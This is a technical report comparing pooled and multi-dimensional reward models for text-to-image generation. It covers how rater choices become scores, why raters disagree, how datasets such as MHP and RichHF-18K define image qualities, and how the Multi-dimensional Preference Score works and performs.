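# Scoring generated images on several qualities instead of one preference score

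## From one preference score to several

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train it on very many captioned images. This teaches it a broad range of objects, styles and words, but not which of the many possible pictures for a prompt people would like best. The gap was easy to see in early systems. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators check pictures that users had generated with Stable Diffusion, and about 21% contained distorted, missing or duplicated body parts.

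Developers now correct such faults with human choices. Raters look at two images for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A reward model, which scores an image for a given prompt, learns to predict these picks. The developers then train the generator to produce images that score highly.

Most reward models are trained on overall preferences and produce a pooled score, a single number that merges all criteria and all raters. The alternative is to score several qualities, called dimensions, separately. The usual dimensions are aesthetics, detail, prompt faithfulness (how well the image shows what the prompt asks for) and plausibility (freedom from artefacts and from impossible anatomy, objects or physics). A person or an algorithm must then set how much each dimension counts.

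### How choices become a score

Nearly all pooled scores rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each image a number r and turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If two images have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen, and a gap of 2 raises the higher-scoring image's probability to about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser) averaged over all pairs.

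Suppose 100 raters compare images A and B, and 60 of them choose A. If d is the gap r_A − r_B, the average loss on this pair is −0.6 log sigmoid(d) − 0.4 log(1 − sigmoid(d)). The loss is lowest when sigmoid(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. A real reward model fits many thousands of pairs at once, so it will only come near this target. The calculation uses only the vote counts, so it doesn't reflect why 40 raters chose B.

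*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices through a web application where users could pick either image or declare a tie. A tie entered training as half a vote for each image, so one undecided user pulls the two scores together exactly as two convinced users with opposite tastes do. As *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes, this reflects the assumption in a standard Bradley–Terry fit that differing feedback is a set of noisy readings of one true preference.

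Developers can use a trained reward model in two ways. The simpler one is best-of-n selection, in which the generator produces n images for a prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the generator. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective as the average reward minus a penalty, β · KL(p_new ‖ p_original). The KL term measures how far the tuned generator has moved from the original, and β sets its weight. No person looks at the new images in either case, so errors in the reward model pass into the output.

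### Pooled scores from 2023 to 2026

Three pooled scores appeared in 2023. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Human Preference Score (HPS). It came from fine-tuning CLIP, a model that measures how closely a text and an image match, on 25,205 choices from a public Discord channel. ImageReward was trained on 136,892 comparisons by paid annotators. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on more than half a million choices by users of their application. PickScore agreed with held-out choices 70.5% of the time. Human experts guessed the same choices correctly 68.0% of the time, though they did not know what the users had in mind.

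Later pooled scorers use larger models and more votes. For *HPSv3* (2025), the main one of that year, Ma, Shui and colleagues collected 1.17 million comparisons and replaced CLIP with a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. On their own test set, HPSv3's preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which it picked the image people had picked, was 76.9%, compared with 65.6% for PickScore and 58.6% for ImageReward. *DiT-Reward* (2026) reports 77.6% on that test set, and *HPSv3++* (2026) reports 86.7%. Arena, a company that runs public contests between AI models, has the largest collection of votes. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a pooled scorer on about 5 million of Arena's votes.

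HPSv3++ outputs one number, although its annotators judged prompt faithfulness and aesthetics separately. The jump in its accuracy came with a late training stage that added unlabelled images from generators of varying ability and let the scoring adapt to them. The separate labels do not explain the model's high accuracy. They were introduced in an earlier stage, after which accuracy was 76.5%, slightly below its starting point.

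### What one number mixes together

A scorer can become more accurate at predicting overall choices without judging each quality well. Two images for the same prompt usually differ in style, artefacts and content, so a model can often predict the preferred image from looks alone. Su and colleagues held the image fixed and offered two descriptions, one right and one wrong, so that aesthetics could not help. On Winoground, a set of descriptions that use the same things in different arrangements, HPSv3 gave the right description the higher score in 66.9% of cases. PickScore did so in 54.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model without any preference training, did so in 83.4%.

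Su and colleagues conclude that training on preferences weakens a model's understanding of content. Their comparison with HPSv3 is imperfect because they treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as its starting point, whereas Ma and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between those versions. But Su and colleagues also found the loss when they fine-tuned a smaller model on the ImageReward comparisons, which strongly supports their conclusion.

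Other pooled scorers err in the opposite direction. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that scorers built on CLIP and similar models give an image a lower score when it contains attractive detail that the prompt does not mention. In their test, ImageReward ranked the richer of two images first in only 58% of pairs, compared with 75% for PickScore. The test counted the richer image as better because it came from a more elaborate prompt, so these results are weaker evidence than fresh human votes. Kirstain and colleagues had themselves noticed that PickScore sometimes chose the prettier image even when it was less faithful to the prompt.

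Every pooled score thus determines how much of one quality can make up for a lack of another, but people seldom choose that tradeoff deliberately. ImageReward is a partial exception. Xu and colleagues gave their annotators written rules for conflicts. Fidelity (a realistic and well-formed image) and harmlessness should usually outweigh a match with the prompt, unless one image matched much better and was only slightly worse on the rest. The annotators applied these rules as they ranked the images, and users can't remove the rules' effect from the published score, so someone who needs an exact diagram more than an attractive one gets the same ranking as everyone else.

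Training a generator on such a score makes the problem worse. Ban and colleagues optimised an image generator against their Arena scorer alone and found that the reward kept rising while actual image quality soon levelled off and then fell. This is consistent with the explanation in *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) that a generator can raise a single opaque score through brightness, contrast or saturation while neglecting the prompt.

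### Why raters divide

Divided judgements, in which raters split, are common. Two of the ImageReward annotators agreed on about 65% of pairs, even after training and with written rules. The 60/40 split in the worked example could come from any of three quite different groups of people.

**Raters weigh criteria differently.** *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a scorer that rates images on separate dimensions. It shows two pictures for a prompt that asks for two boats on a river. One is more beautiful and the other matches the prompt better. All 100 raters could agree on both points and still split over which picture they prefer, because 60 of them care more about beauty.

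**Raters judge the same criterion differently.** Even if everyone judges only beauty, 60 people may find image A more beautiful while 40 choose B. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) had about 15 people rate each image on aesthetic quality alone, and people often ranked the same two images in opposite orders. When two people disagree like this, a score that is the same for everyone can match only one of them.

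**Each rater is unsure.** All 100 people lean slightly towards A, and each would choose it about six times in ten if asked repeatedly. Some may have no preference until they have to choose. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which is about rating language models, argues that some recorded choices reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak ones, and some reflect none. The ratings that Maerten and colleagues collected also suggest this. When they left out pairs that a person had rated almost equally, their predictor's accuracy rose from about 66% to nearly 80%.

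Vote counts cannot distinguish these groups, and even richer data do not settle every comparison. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) had two panels of five professional designers rank the output of four image generators on one criterion at a time. The designers split three to two on 46.6% of pairs. Random choices would produce that split on 62.5% of pairs, so the designers agreed more than chance would predict, but not a great deal more. Asking a narrower question did not reliably increase agreement. The designers agreed less about colour harmony than about overall preference, although they judged different prompts for each.

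To find out what kind of disagreement this was, Zhu and colleagues counted cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random rankings would produce a cycle for about 21% of prompts. The designers' rankings produced one for 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion. From this they infer that the designers share a weak common taste with individual noise, rather than falling into camps with incompatible tastes. That inference is probably too strong, because low cycle rates are much weaker evidence against two camps than against many. If five raters fall into two camps, each with its own fixed order, the larger camp wins every vote and no cycle can arise.

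### What separate scores can and cannot address

Separate scores can account for raters who weigh criteria differently. Suppose image A gets 8 for aesthetics and 4 for prompt faithfulness, and image B gets 5 and 8. A rater who weights aesthetics at 0.7 and faithfulness at 0.3 prefers A, which totals 6.8 to B's 5.9. A rater with the reverse weights prefers B, which totals 7.1 to A's 5.2. The same scores produce both preferences, and they also produce the 60/40 split if 60 raters in 100 hold the first set of weights and the rest hold the second. A pooled score would show only that A was ahead by 0.41.

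Scoring each criterion separately does not capture differences of taste within a criterion. An aesthetics score averaged over all raters, for example, still hides their disagreements about what looks good. To capture these, a model has to predict either ratings for particular people or groups, or a score distribution, which gives the probability of each possible rating of an image. Predicting ratings for particular people or groups requires data that record who chose what. Pick-a-Pic includes this information, so *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) could fit separate rewards to 631 of its users.

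When raters are unsure, the scoring method needs some measure of confidence, such as ties, repeated questions or an uncertainty estimate in the model. HPSv3 estimates uncertainty by representing each image's score as a bell curve with a mean and a spread, and averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over both images' curves. This raised accuracy on its own test set only slightly, from 76.3% to 76.9%. A wide curve also does not show whether raters were unsure or firmly disagreed with each other. Ma and colleagues had already removed most of the disagreement from the pairs they had annotated. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, and only pairs with more than 95% confidence in the result were used for training, which would have excluded a pair with a 60/40 split.

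There is a reasonable case for keeping a single score, because it requires only one question per pair of images and reflects whatever affects people's preferences, including qualities that no list of dimensions names. Zhu and colleagues, who favour separate criteria for graphic design, accept that one overall label captures most of the signal for photographic images. The accuracy comparisons are inconclusive. HPSv3 outperforms the scorer of Zhang and colleagues on HPSv3's own test set, 76.9% to 64.3%, but it was trained on far more recent images. On the older ImageReward test set, it does slightly worse, 66.8% to 67.5%.

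Scoring each quality separately should make trade-offs between qualities visible and let people change them. But it requires more labels, a list of qualities that somebody has to draw up, and a combination rule, which is a formula that turns the several scores back into one score or ranking. It may also be worse than a single score at predicting which image people prefer overall. The rest of this report examines these benefits and drawbacks.

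## Which qualities are scored, and how people label them

Before training separate scores, a research group has to choose the qualities, define them, and tell raters how to record a judgement. Groups have made these choices quite differently, and some of the differences are not clear from the names they use.

### One word, different faults

*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced RichHF-18K, a dataset of about 18,000 generated images scored for plausibility, prompt faithfulness, aesthetics and overall quality. Signs of implausibility include distorted, missing or extra body parts, distorted objects, garbled or misspelled text, nonsensical content and excessive blur. Most of these faults don't count if the prompt asked for them. An image is unfaithful to the prompt if something it asked for is missing, or if an attribute, action, number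 or position is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues chose aesthetics, detail quality, semantic alignment and an overall assessment for their Multi-dimensional Human Preference (MHP) dataset. Aesthetics covers composition, light, colour, clarity, tone, style, depth of field, atmosphere and artistry. Semantic alignment is how closely the image follows the prompt. Detail quality covers fine detail, such as the texture of hair, but also distorted faces, hands and limbs, deformed objects and overall blur. In RichHF-18K, most of those faults come under plausibility. A high detail score in MHP can therefore mean that an image is finely drawn, that its anatomy is correct, or both.

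*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses five dimensions for images: alignment, composition, quality, fidelity, and safety and emotion. It divides these into 18 narrower dimensions and then into 61 yes-or-no questions. Fidelity includes hands, bodies and faces, and the top level for a face is "very beautiful", so a plain face with no errors can lose points for fidelity.

*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) scores alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. Unusually, it separates realism from physical plausibility, which suggests that a picture can look like a photograph and still show something impossible. The full definitions are unpublished, so it is unclear which of the two would cover a malformed hand.

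The table shows where several faults belong under the three published sets of definitions.

| Fault | RichHF-18K | MHP | VisionReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hand with six fingers | Plausibility | Detail quality | Fidelity |
| A blurred picture | Plausibility | Aesthetics and detail quality | Quality |
| Misspelled text | Plausibility | Not named | Not named |
| A plain but well-formed face | Not named | Not named | Fidelity |
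| A missing object | Alignment | Semantic alignment | Alignment |

Other terms also vary in meaning between papers. In VisionReward, composition means how the picture is arranged, including its symmetry and the prominence of its subject. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) uses "compositional correctness" for whether objects are where the prompt puts them, which is a form of prompt faithfulness. *Quality Assessment for AI Generated Images with Instruction Tuning* (2024) uses three categories, quality, authenticity and correspondence, and limits quality to visual properties such as brightness, colour and clarity. Accuracy on "detail" or "composition" in one dataset is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in another unless the definitions match.

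Definitions can also overlap within a single dataset. In MHP, a blurred image can lose points for aesthetics, which includes clarity, and again for detail quality. The two scores will then correlate partly because of how Zhang and colleagues defined them, and adding them together will count the blur twice. Zhang and colleagues also define semantic alignment so that redundant content lowers the score, as missing content does. Raters who follow this definition may therefore mark down the attractive extra detail that, according to Ba and colleagues, reward models already undervalue.

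### How Zhang and colleagues built MHP

Zhang and colleagues began with 59,396 prompts from two public collections and an in-house platform for designers. Annotators sorted the prompts into seven categories, such as characters, scenes and food, and removed incoherent ones, which left 52,057. Some categories had too few prompts, so the researchers had GPT-4 write more for them. After another round of checks, the set contained 66,389 prompts.

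Nine generators then produced 607,541 images, usually two to four per prompt from each model. Just over a third of the images came from one in-house model. The researchers formed 918,315 pairs of images that shared a prompt. The two images came from different generators in about 80% of the pairs, and from the same generator with different settings in the rest.

For each pair, a rater scored both images from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail quality, semantic alignment and overall quality. Zhang and colleagues kept only the order of the two scores, so scores of 5 and 1 and scores of 5 and 4 both become a win for the first image. Equal scores become a tie, which counts as 0.5 for each image.

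Three raters judged every pair, and the researchers averaged the results. They do not specify whether they averaged before or after turning ratings into wins, and the order can change the winner. Suppose two raters give image A a 3 and image B a 2, while the third gives A a 1 and B a 5. The average ratings are 2.3 for A and 3 for B, so B wins. If each rater's scores are first turned into a win or a loss, A wins by two to one. In either case, the training formula allows only a win, a loss or a tie as its target, so the target does not record that the raters disagreed.

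Zhang and colleagues told raters to base the overall label on the three named qualities and their own preferences, whereas Pick-a-Pic users just chose the image they preferred. This probably makes the overall label easier to predict from the separate ones than a spontaneous choice would be.

### Marked faults and illustrated scales

Liang and colleagues labelled far fewer images but recorded much more about each one. Their raters first clicked on every spot that looked wrong, using one kind of point for artefacts and another for conflicts with the prompt. Each point stood for a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height. The raters then clicked on the words in the prompt that the image failed to match. They gave the four scores, from 1 to 5, last, because Liang and colleagues wanted the scores to rest on the marked faults. The 27 raters spent about 3,000 hours on the task.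 Three raters labelled each image, which works out to a little over three minutes per image for each rater.

The researchers averaged the three raters' scores, took a majority vote on each word, and averaged the discs into a heatmap. The heatmap shows some disagreement that the average score doesn't. A spot has a value of 1 if all three raters marked it and about 0.33 if only one did. But an average plausibility score of 3 could come from three ratings of 3 or from ratings of 1, 3 and 5.

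Marking regions also has weaknesses. A missing object has no location, so raters could mark only the word for it. Liang and colleagues noticed that raters marked faces and hands more often than necessary, and repeatedly told the raters to be less fussy. Faces and hands did contain more faults than other areas, but people also look at them more closely, so this dataset's plausibility scores may give human anatomy somewhat more weight than the written definition suggests.

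Jin and colleagues tried to make each score mean the same thing to every rater. Their annotation guide describes five levels for each dimension and illustrates every level with 15 to 20 scored images. An image scored 4 may have one or two subtle defects, while one scored 3 has more obvious errors in the subject or a clear loss of quality. To score a new image, raters look for the examples it most resembles. They then compare it with other images for the same prompt at the same level, and move it half a point up or down if they see a difference. The final scale runs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

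This procedure records both how good an image is and how it compares with others of similar quality. Two images that would have tied at 4 can end up at 4 and 4.5. However, raters have to consult a long guide constantly. Jin and colleagues also kept adding difficult cases and replacing examples during labeling, so early and late labels may follow slightly different standards.

Jin and colleagues argue that a distribution represents visual preference better than a single value does, but the labels contain little direct evidence of disagreement. A training image usually receives one score. Several people score each test image, but the researchers drop the highest and lowest scores before combining the rest. For example, ratings of 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5 become 3, 3 and 4. This limits the influence of careless raters, but it also removes the strongest disagreement.

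### Comparisons against ratings

A comparison shows which image is better, but not whether either is good. Two images can tie on MHP's detail quality whether both have mangled hands or both have perfect ones, so a developer who wants to reject every image with visible artefacts needs ratings instead.

Ratings depend on how each person uses the scale. If a harsh rater and a lenient rater score different images, the difference in their habits looks like a difference in image quality. MHP avoids this problem because the same person scores both images in a pair. A harsh rater who gives 2 and 1 produces the same label as a lenient rater who gives 5 and 4.

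Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested ratings and pairwise comparisons on the same pictures with the same people. They recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting and divided them into three panels of five. Each panel judged 50 paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. The specialists first rated every painting from 1 to 5. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs, and could choose either painting or declare a tie.

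The experts agreed more closely when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts also used the rating scale very differently. One expert's average rating was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of each expert's ratings that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%.

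Kendall's W uses only the order of the paintings, so the gap in W cannot come from some experts scoring more harshly than others. A more likely cause is that a five-point scale forces many of the 50 paintings into ties, while hundreds of comparisons can separate them. Zhao and colleagues still found an advantage for comparisons when both methods used the same number of judgements, so collecting more answers does not fully explain it. The experts may also have become more consistent because they made the comparisons second, when they already knew the paintings.

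Comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time, while ratings took 7. The benefit of comparisons was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour, which suggests that they help most when a criterion is vague. They may add less for prompt faithfulness, where a rater can often check the answer by counting objects, but Zhao and colleagues did not test that.

Zhao and colleagues combine comparisons with ratings. The comparisons determine the order of the paintings, and a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on fix the scale. Using these paintings as fixed points reduced the average gap between scores calculated by two different methods from 0.282 to 0.157 points on the five-point scale. A developer could therefore collect ratings for a small, carefully chosen set of images and spend the rest of the budget on comparisons.

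### Removing raters who disagree

Zhang and colleagues recruited 210 people for MHP, gave them a trial task and disqualified anyone whose answers differed strongly from the majority's. The final group of 198 consisted of 170 people who labelled images and 28 inspectors, who checked 20% of the labels. If an inspector's judgement differed significantly from the raters', the researchers discarded the labels and had the pair labelled again. Jin and colleagues also used data only from raters whose accuracy in an audit passed a set threshold.

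Such checks are useful because some people skip the prompt or click at random, and a rater who disagrees with everyone about whether a picture contains two boats has probably made a mistake. However, a rater who disagrees as much about aesthetics may have an unusual but stable taste, and a test against the majority cannot distinguish that from carelessness. Losing a dozen recruits probably had a limited effect on MHP. The inspections may have mattered more, because they replaced judgements that differed from those of a small group of inspectors.

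A better test of carelessness is whether people agree with themselves. Zhao and colleagues repeated some items without warning, and their experts gave the same answer to between 78.3% and 93.3% of the repeated pairs. Each expert's own comparisons also contained cycles, like those that Zhu and colleagues counted in majority votes, in less than 5% of the possible sets of three paintings. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the experts who differed most from the group but kept all of them.

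In *EvalMuse-40K* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2024), three people rated each of 40,000 images on a five-point scale for how faithfully it followed its prompt. When the highest and lowest scores differed by at least two points, the researchers collected more ratings for that image, up to six in total. This makes the average more reliable without treating the dissenter as wrong. But the final label is still an average, so anyone studying the disagreement needs the individual ratings.

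### The halo effect

People who rate an image on several qualities may not judge each one independently. In the halo effect, a good general impression raises a person's ratings of every quality, even those that have little to do with the impression. If the effect were strong enough, scores for aesthetics, detail and plausibility would all match the overall score.

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested for a halo effect, in which people judge an image more favorably because the face in it is attractive. They showed 47 participants sets of four faces and told them all the images were AI-generated, though two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the images by fidelity or quality, and others by aesthetic preference. Participants later rated how attractive each face was.

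The researchers then compared only the two real photographs in each set, since neither could contain generation errors. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked about fidelity. This halo effect was weaker with the narrower fidelity question than with the aesthetic one (p = 0.028).

One weakness of the experiment is that real photographs also differ in sharpness and lighting, and a better photograph can make a face look more attractive. Some of the link may therefore reflect real differences in image quality. The effect is still large enough to be a concern. Mannering and colleagues used the participants' rankings to simulate a contest between attractive generated faces and less attractive real ones. Under the fidelity instruction, the generated faces finished about 117 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning about two contests in three.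 When the real faces were somewhat more attractive, the two groups were almost level.

Reward models trained on human choices show a similar pattern. Mannering and colleagues edited photographs to make faces more or less attractive and measured how closely each model's score followed the change. The correlation was 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for the scorer trained on MHP, but only 0.30 for ImageReward. ImageReward's written rules put less emphasis on personal taste, which may explain the difference, though the models also differ in their images and design.

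Parthasarathy and colleagues had more than 40 AI researchers compare pairs of images overall and on six qualities: aesthetics, artefacts, anatomy, compositional correctness, the presence of the requested objects, and style. The overall rating correlated strongly with every quality except the presence of the requested objects. Compositional correctness correlated strongly with the presence of the requested objects, but anatomy correlated weakly with artefacts, and aesthetics correlated weakly with style.

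These correlations could reflect a halo effect, especially because one person gave all the ratings for a pair, but they do not prove one. A weak generator may produce pictures that are both ugly and malformed, and an overall judgement should depend on the qualities that matter to people. Some of the separate qualities were also only weakly correlated, which suggests that raters were not simply repeating one general impression.

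MHP provides further evidence against a very strong halo. Zhang and colleagues tested existing pooled scores against each set of labels. PickScore picked the winner in 71% of pairs on both aesthetics and semantic alignment, but in only 57% on detail quality. ImageReward did so in 75% on each of the first two and 58% on detail quality. If raters had chosen the same image in a pair for every quality, each model's accuracy would have been the same on all three.

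RichHF-18K shows a similar gap. PickScore's correlation with the human ratings was 0.35 for prompt faithfulness, 0.13 for aesthetics and 0.01 for plausibility. PickScore was trained to compare images for the same prompt, so correlations across different prompts may understate its ability. Still, both datasets suggest that raters can judge malformed details separately from the rest of the image and that a pooled score can omit much of that information.

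## How the Multi-dimensional Preference Score works

Zhang and colleagues used the four MHP labels to train the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS), which gives an image a separate score for each label.

The Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS) is a single network that takes the dimension as an extra input, given as a short list of words. With a separate model for each score, every new dimension would have needed another model.

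| Dimension | Words that stand for it |
|---|---|
| Aesthetics | light, color, clarity, tone, style, ambiance, artistry |
| Detail quality | shape, face, hair, hands, limbs, structure, instance, texture |
| Prompt faithfulness | quantity, attributes, position, number, location |
| Overall | all twenty words above |

In principle, a developer could write a new list and get a new score without retraining. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and all their results come from these four lists.

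### From three inputs to a score

MPS starts from CLIP, as do PickScore and HPS v2, the successor to HPS introduced in *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023). PickScore and HPS v2 compress the whole image into one vector (a list of numbers) and the whole prompt into another. Their score is a scaled dot product of the two vectors, which is large when the vectors point in similar directions. Zhang and colleagues argue that this compression loses much of the detail in the image and the prompt. MPS instead keeps one vector for each patch of the image and one for each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt.

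CLIP therefore produces three sets of vectors: X_v for the image patches, X_t for the prompt tokens and X_c for the words that stand for dimension c. MPS first compares the dimension's words with the prompt's tokens:

relevance = X_c X_tᵀ W_c + b_c

W_c and b_c are learned parameters. MPS averages the result over the dimension's words, which leaves one relevance value for each prompt token. It then turns these values into a mask, M_c, in which tokens above a similarity threshold get 0 and the rest get minus infinity.

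The next step, cross-attention, combines the image with the tokens that remain:

CA = softmax(X_v W_q (X_t W_k)ᵀ / √d + M_c) X_t W_v

Here d is the length of the vectors, and W_q, W_k and W_v are more learned parameters. For each image patch, the softmax exponentiates a row of numbers and scales the results to add up to 1, which gives the weights on the prompt tokens. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so a masked token gets no weight.

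Finally, MPS takes a dot product:

S(x, y | c) = α f_vt · f_t

S is the score of image y for prompt x on dimension c. The vector f_vt is the cross-attention output for a special token that summarises the image, f_t is CLIP's summary of the whole prompt, and α is a learned number. Zhang and colleagues included f_t because a short prompt may contain no words related to the chosen dimension. The masked words can still influence the score through f_t, but f_t does not change with the image or the dimension.

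The published formula is probably incomplete. It builds f_vt entirely from prompt tokens, and the image affects only their weights. If only one token passed the mask, its weight would always be 1, and every image for that prompt would get the same score. The working model presumably also adds the image's own vectors to the output, as attention layers usually do.

### One prompt through the mask

Zhang and colleagues use heatmaps to show which words in a prompt are most relevant to each dimension. In one example, the prompt is "a black alpaca wearing pink suit eating fancy food, inside a restaurant". The aesthetics map highlights "pink". The prompt faithfulness map highlights "pink suit" and "inside", which give an attribute and a position. The detail map highlights "alpaca" and "fancy food", things whose shape and texture could be rendered wrongly.

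Ignoring the other words, suppose the softmax receives a 2 for "alpaca", a 1 for "pink" and a 0 for "inside" before masking. Without a mask, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the mask for prompt faithfulness removes "alpaca", the weights on "pink" and "inside" become 0.73 and 0.27. The same image and prompt then produce a different vector and therefore a different score.

The mask applies only to the prompt, so MPS uses the whole image for every dimension. The prompt doesn't mention the alpaca's legs, so MPS has to learn from the labels that a malformed leg should lower the detail score.

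The choice of dimension affects the score only through the mask. If two dimensions kept the same tokens, their scores would be identical, even for a beautiful picture with a mangled hand. This could easily happen with a prompt such as "a baseball player throwing a ball", which mentions no colours, lighting or style. But because W_c is learned, the mask need not follow the ordinary meaning of the words. Training can make each dimension keep different tokens, and the rest of the network can then use the mask's pattern to determine which quality to score.

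Some of the published examples suggest that the matching is fairly loose. In their supplement, Zhang and colleagues list "35mm lens" among the quantities that MPS picks out for prompt faithfulness, although it describes a camera and not a number of objects. Their heatmaps show which image regions most affect each score, and for detail these include faces, hair, hands and limbs. The heatmaps suggest that MPS uses sensible parts of the image, but they don't show whether it judges those parts correctly.

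### Training on four labels at once

For each pair of images, MPS calculates two scores on dimension c and converts them into a Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer the first image:

q_1,c = sigmoid(S(x, y_1 | c) − S(x, y_2 | c))

The probability for the second image is q_2,c = 1 − q_1,c. The training loss compares these predictions with the human labels p:

L = Σ_c Σ_i p_i,c (log p_i,c − log q_i,c)

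The label is (1, 0) if the first image won, (0, 1) if the second won and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. *Human Preference Score v2* uses the same loss with one label per pair. MPS adds up the loss over four dimensions with equal weight.

Summing the loss over dimensions matters when the labels conflict. Suppose image A wins on aesthetics and image B wins on detail. A model with one score minimizes its loss on these two labels by scoring the images equally, which gives a total loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A model with two scores can put A ahead by 2 on aesthetics and B ahead by 2 on detail, which reduces the loss to about 0.25.

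Zhang and colleagues started with the weights of CLIP-H, a large version of CLIP, and gave the new layers random starting values. They then trained the whole model for 30,000 steps, using 128 examples per step.

MPS computes its overall score by running the same network again with all twenty words as the dimension, not by combining the other three scores. It therefore has no weights that a user could change. Someone who wants detail to count for more has to combine the separate scores by some other method.

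### Accuracy on MHP

Zhang and colleagues set aside 10,000 pairs for testing. The table shows each scorer's preference accuracy on these pairs as a percentage. CLIP score is the output of CLIP without any preference training. Aesthetic Score is a public model that rates how attractive an image is.

| Scorer | Overall | Aesthetics | Prompt faithfulness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 63.7 | 68.1 | 82.7 | 61.7 |
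| Aesthetic Score | 62.9 | 82.9 | 69.4 | 60.3 |
| ImageReward | 67.5 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 58.3 |
| HPS | 65.5 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 62.1 |
| HPS v2 | 65.5 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 62.1 |
| PickScore | 69.5 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
| MPS | 74.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 |

MPS has the highest accuracy in every column, but the comparison favours it in two ways. First, it was the only scorer trained on MHP, so it had learned from the same group of raters and mostly the same image generators as those in the test. Second, the other scorers each produce only one number, which Zhang and colleagues reused for all four columns. PickScore's 56.7% on detail, for example, measures how often its prediction of overall preference matched the raters' choices on detail.

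The specialist scorers are a better test of MPS on aesthetics and prompt faithfulness. MPS is only about 1 percentage point more accurate than Aesthetic Score on aesthetics and 1.2 points more accurate than CLIP score on prompt faithfulness, although neither specialist was trained on MHP. A developer who needed only these two dimensions could get almost the same accuracy from Aesthetic Score and CLIP score.

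CLIP score also does much better on prompt faithfulness than the four pooled scorers. This fits Su and colleagues' argument that training on overall preferences makes a model worse at assessing content.

MPS's large advantage is in detail, where it is 23 points ahead of the next best scorer, but none of the other scorers specialises in detail. A model trained on labels such as the plausibility ratings of Liang and colleagues would have been a natural comparison. Without one, it is hard to know how much of the 23 points comes from MPS's design and how much from having suitable labels.

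The specialists' results also show that the qualities often conflict. Aesthetic Score picks the winner on aesthetics in 82.9% of pairs but the winner on detail in only 60.3%. The aesthetics and detail labels must differ whenever it is right about one and wrong about the other. They therefore differ in at least 22.5% of pairs, including pairs with a tie on only one quality, and no single score could match both labels in those pairs.

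HPS and HPS v2 have nearly identical scores in the table. Both score 65.51 overall and 73.86 on aesthetics, and on the other two dimensions they differ by 0.01, or one pair in 10,000. Yet the two models were trained on different data, and HPS v2 is more than 10 points ahead on another test set in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues probably ran one model twice by mistake, though it is unclear from the table which one. This does not affect MPS's own results, but the comparison with at least one of the two models is unreliable.

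Zhang and colleagues plot each model's scores against the human labels, and the correlations they report are also hard to reconcile with the table. For MPS these run from 0.70 for overall preference to 0.86 for detail, while PickScore's correlation with detail is only 0.11, in line with its low accuracy. But CLIP score has almost no correlation with the aesthetics labels (−0.002), although it picks the winner on aesthetics in 68% of pairs. Both figures can be right if the correlations compare images across different prompts, where CLIP scores may not be comparable.

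### What the mask adds

To find out which parts of MPS matter, Zhang and colleagues trained simpler versions on MHP. They began with PickScore's architecture, then added cross-attention, then the mask. They also trained four separate models with the full MPS design, each on one kind of label.

| Version | Overall | Aesthetics | Prompt faithfulness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore's architecture | 70.65 | 71.05 | 70.81 | 57.46 |
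| With cross-attention | 74.11 | 71.83 | 73.02 | 58.79 |
| With cross-attention and mask (MPS) | 74.24 | 83.86 | 83.87 | 85.18 |
| Four separate models | 73.51 | 80.54 | 79.68 | 76.81 |

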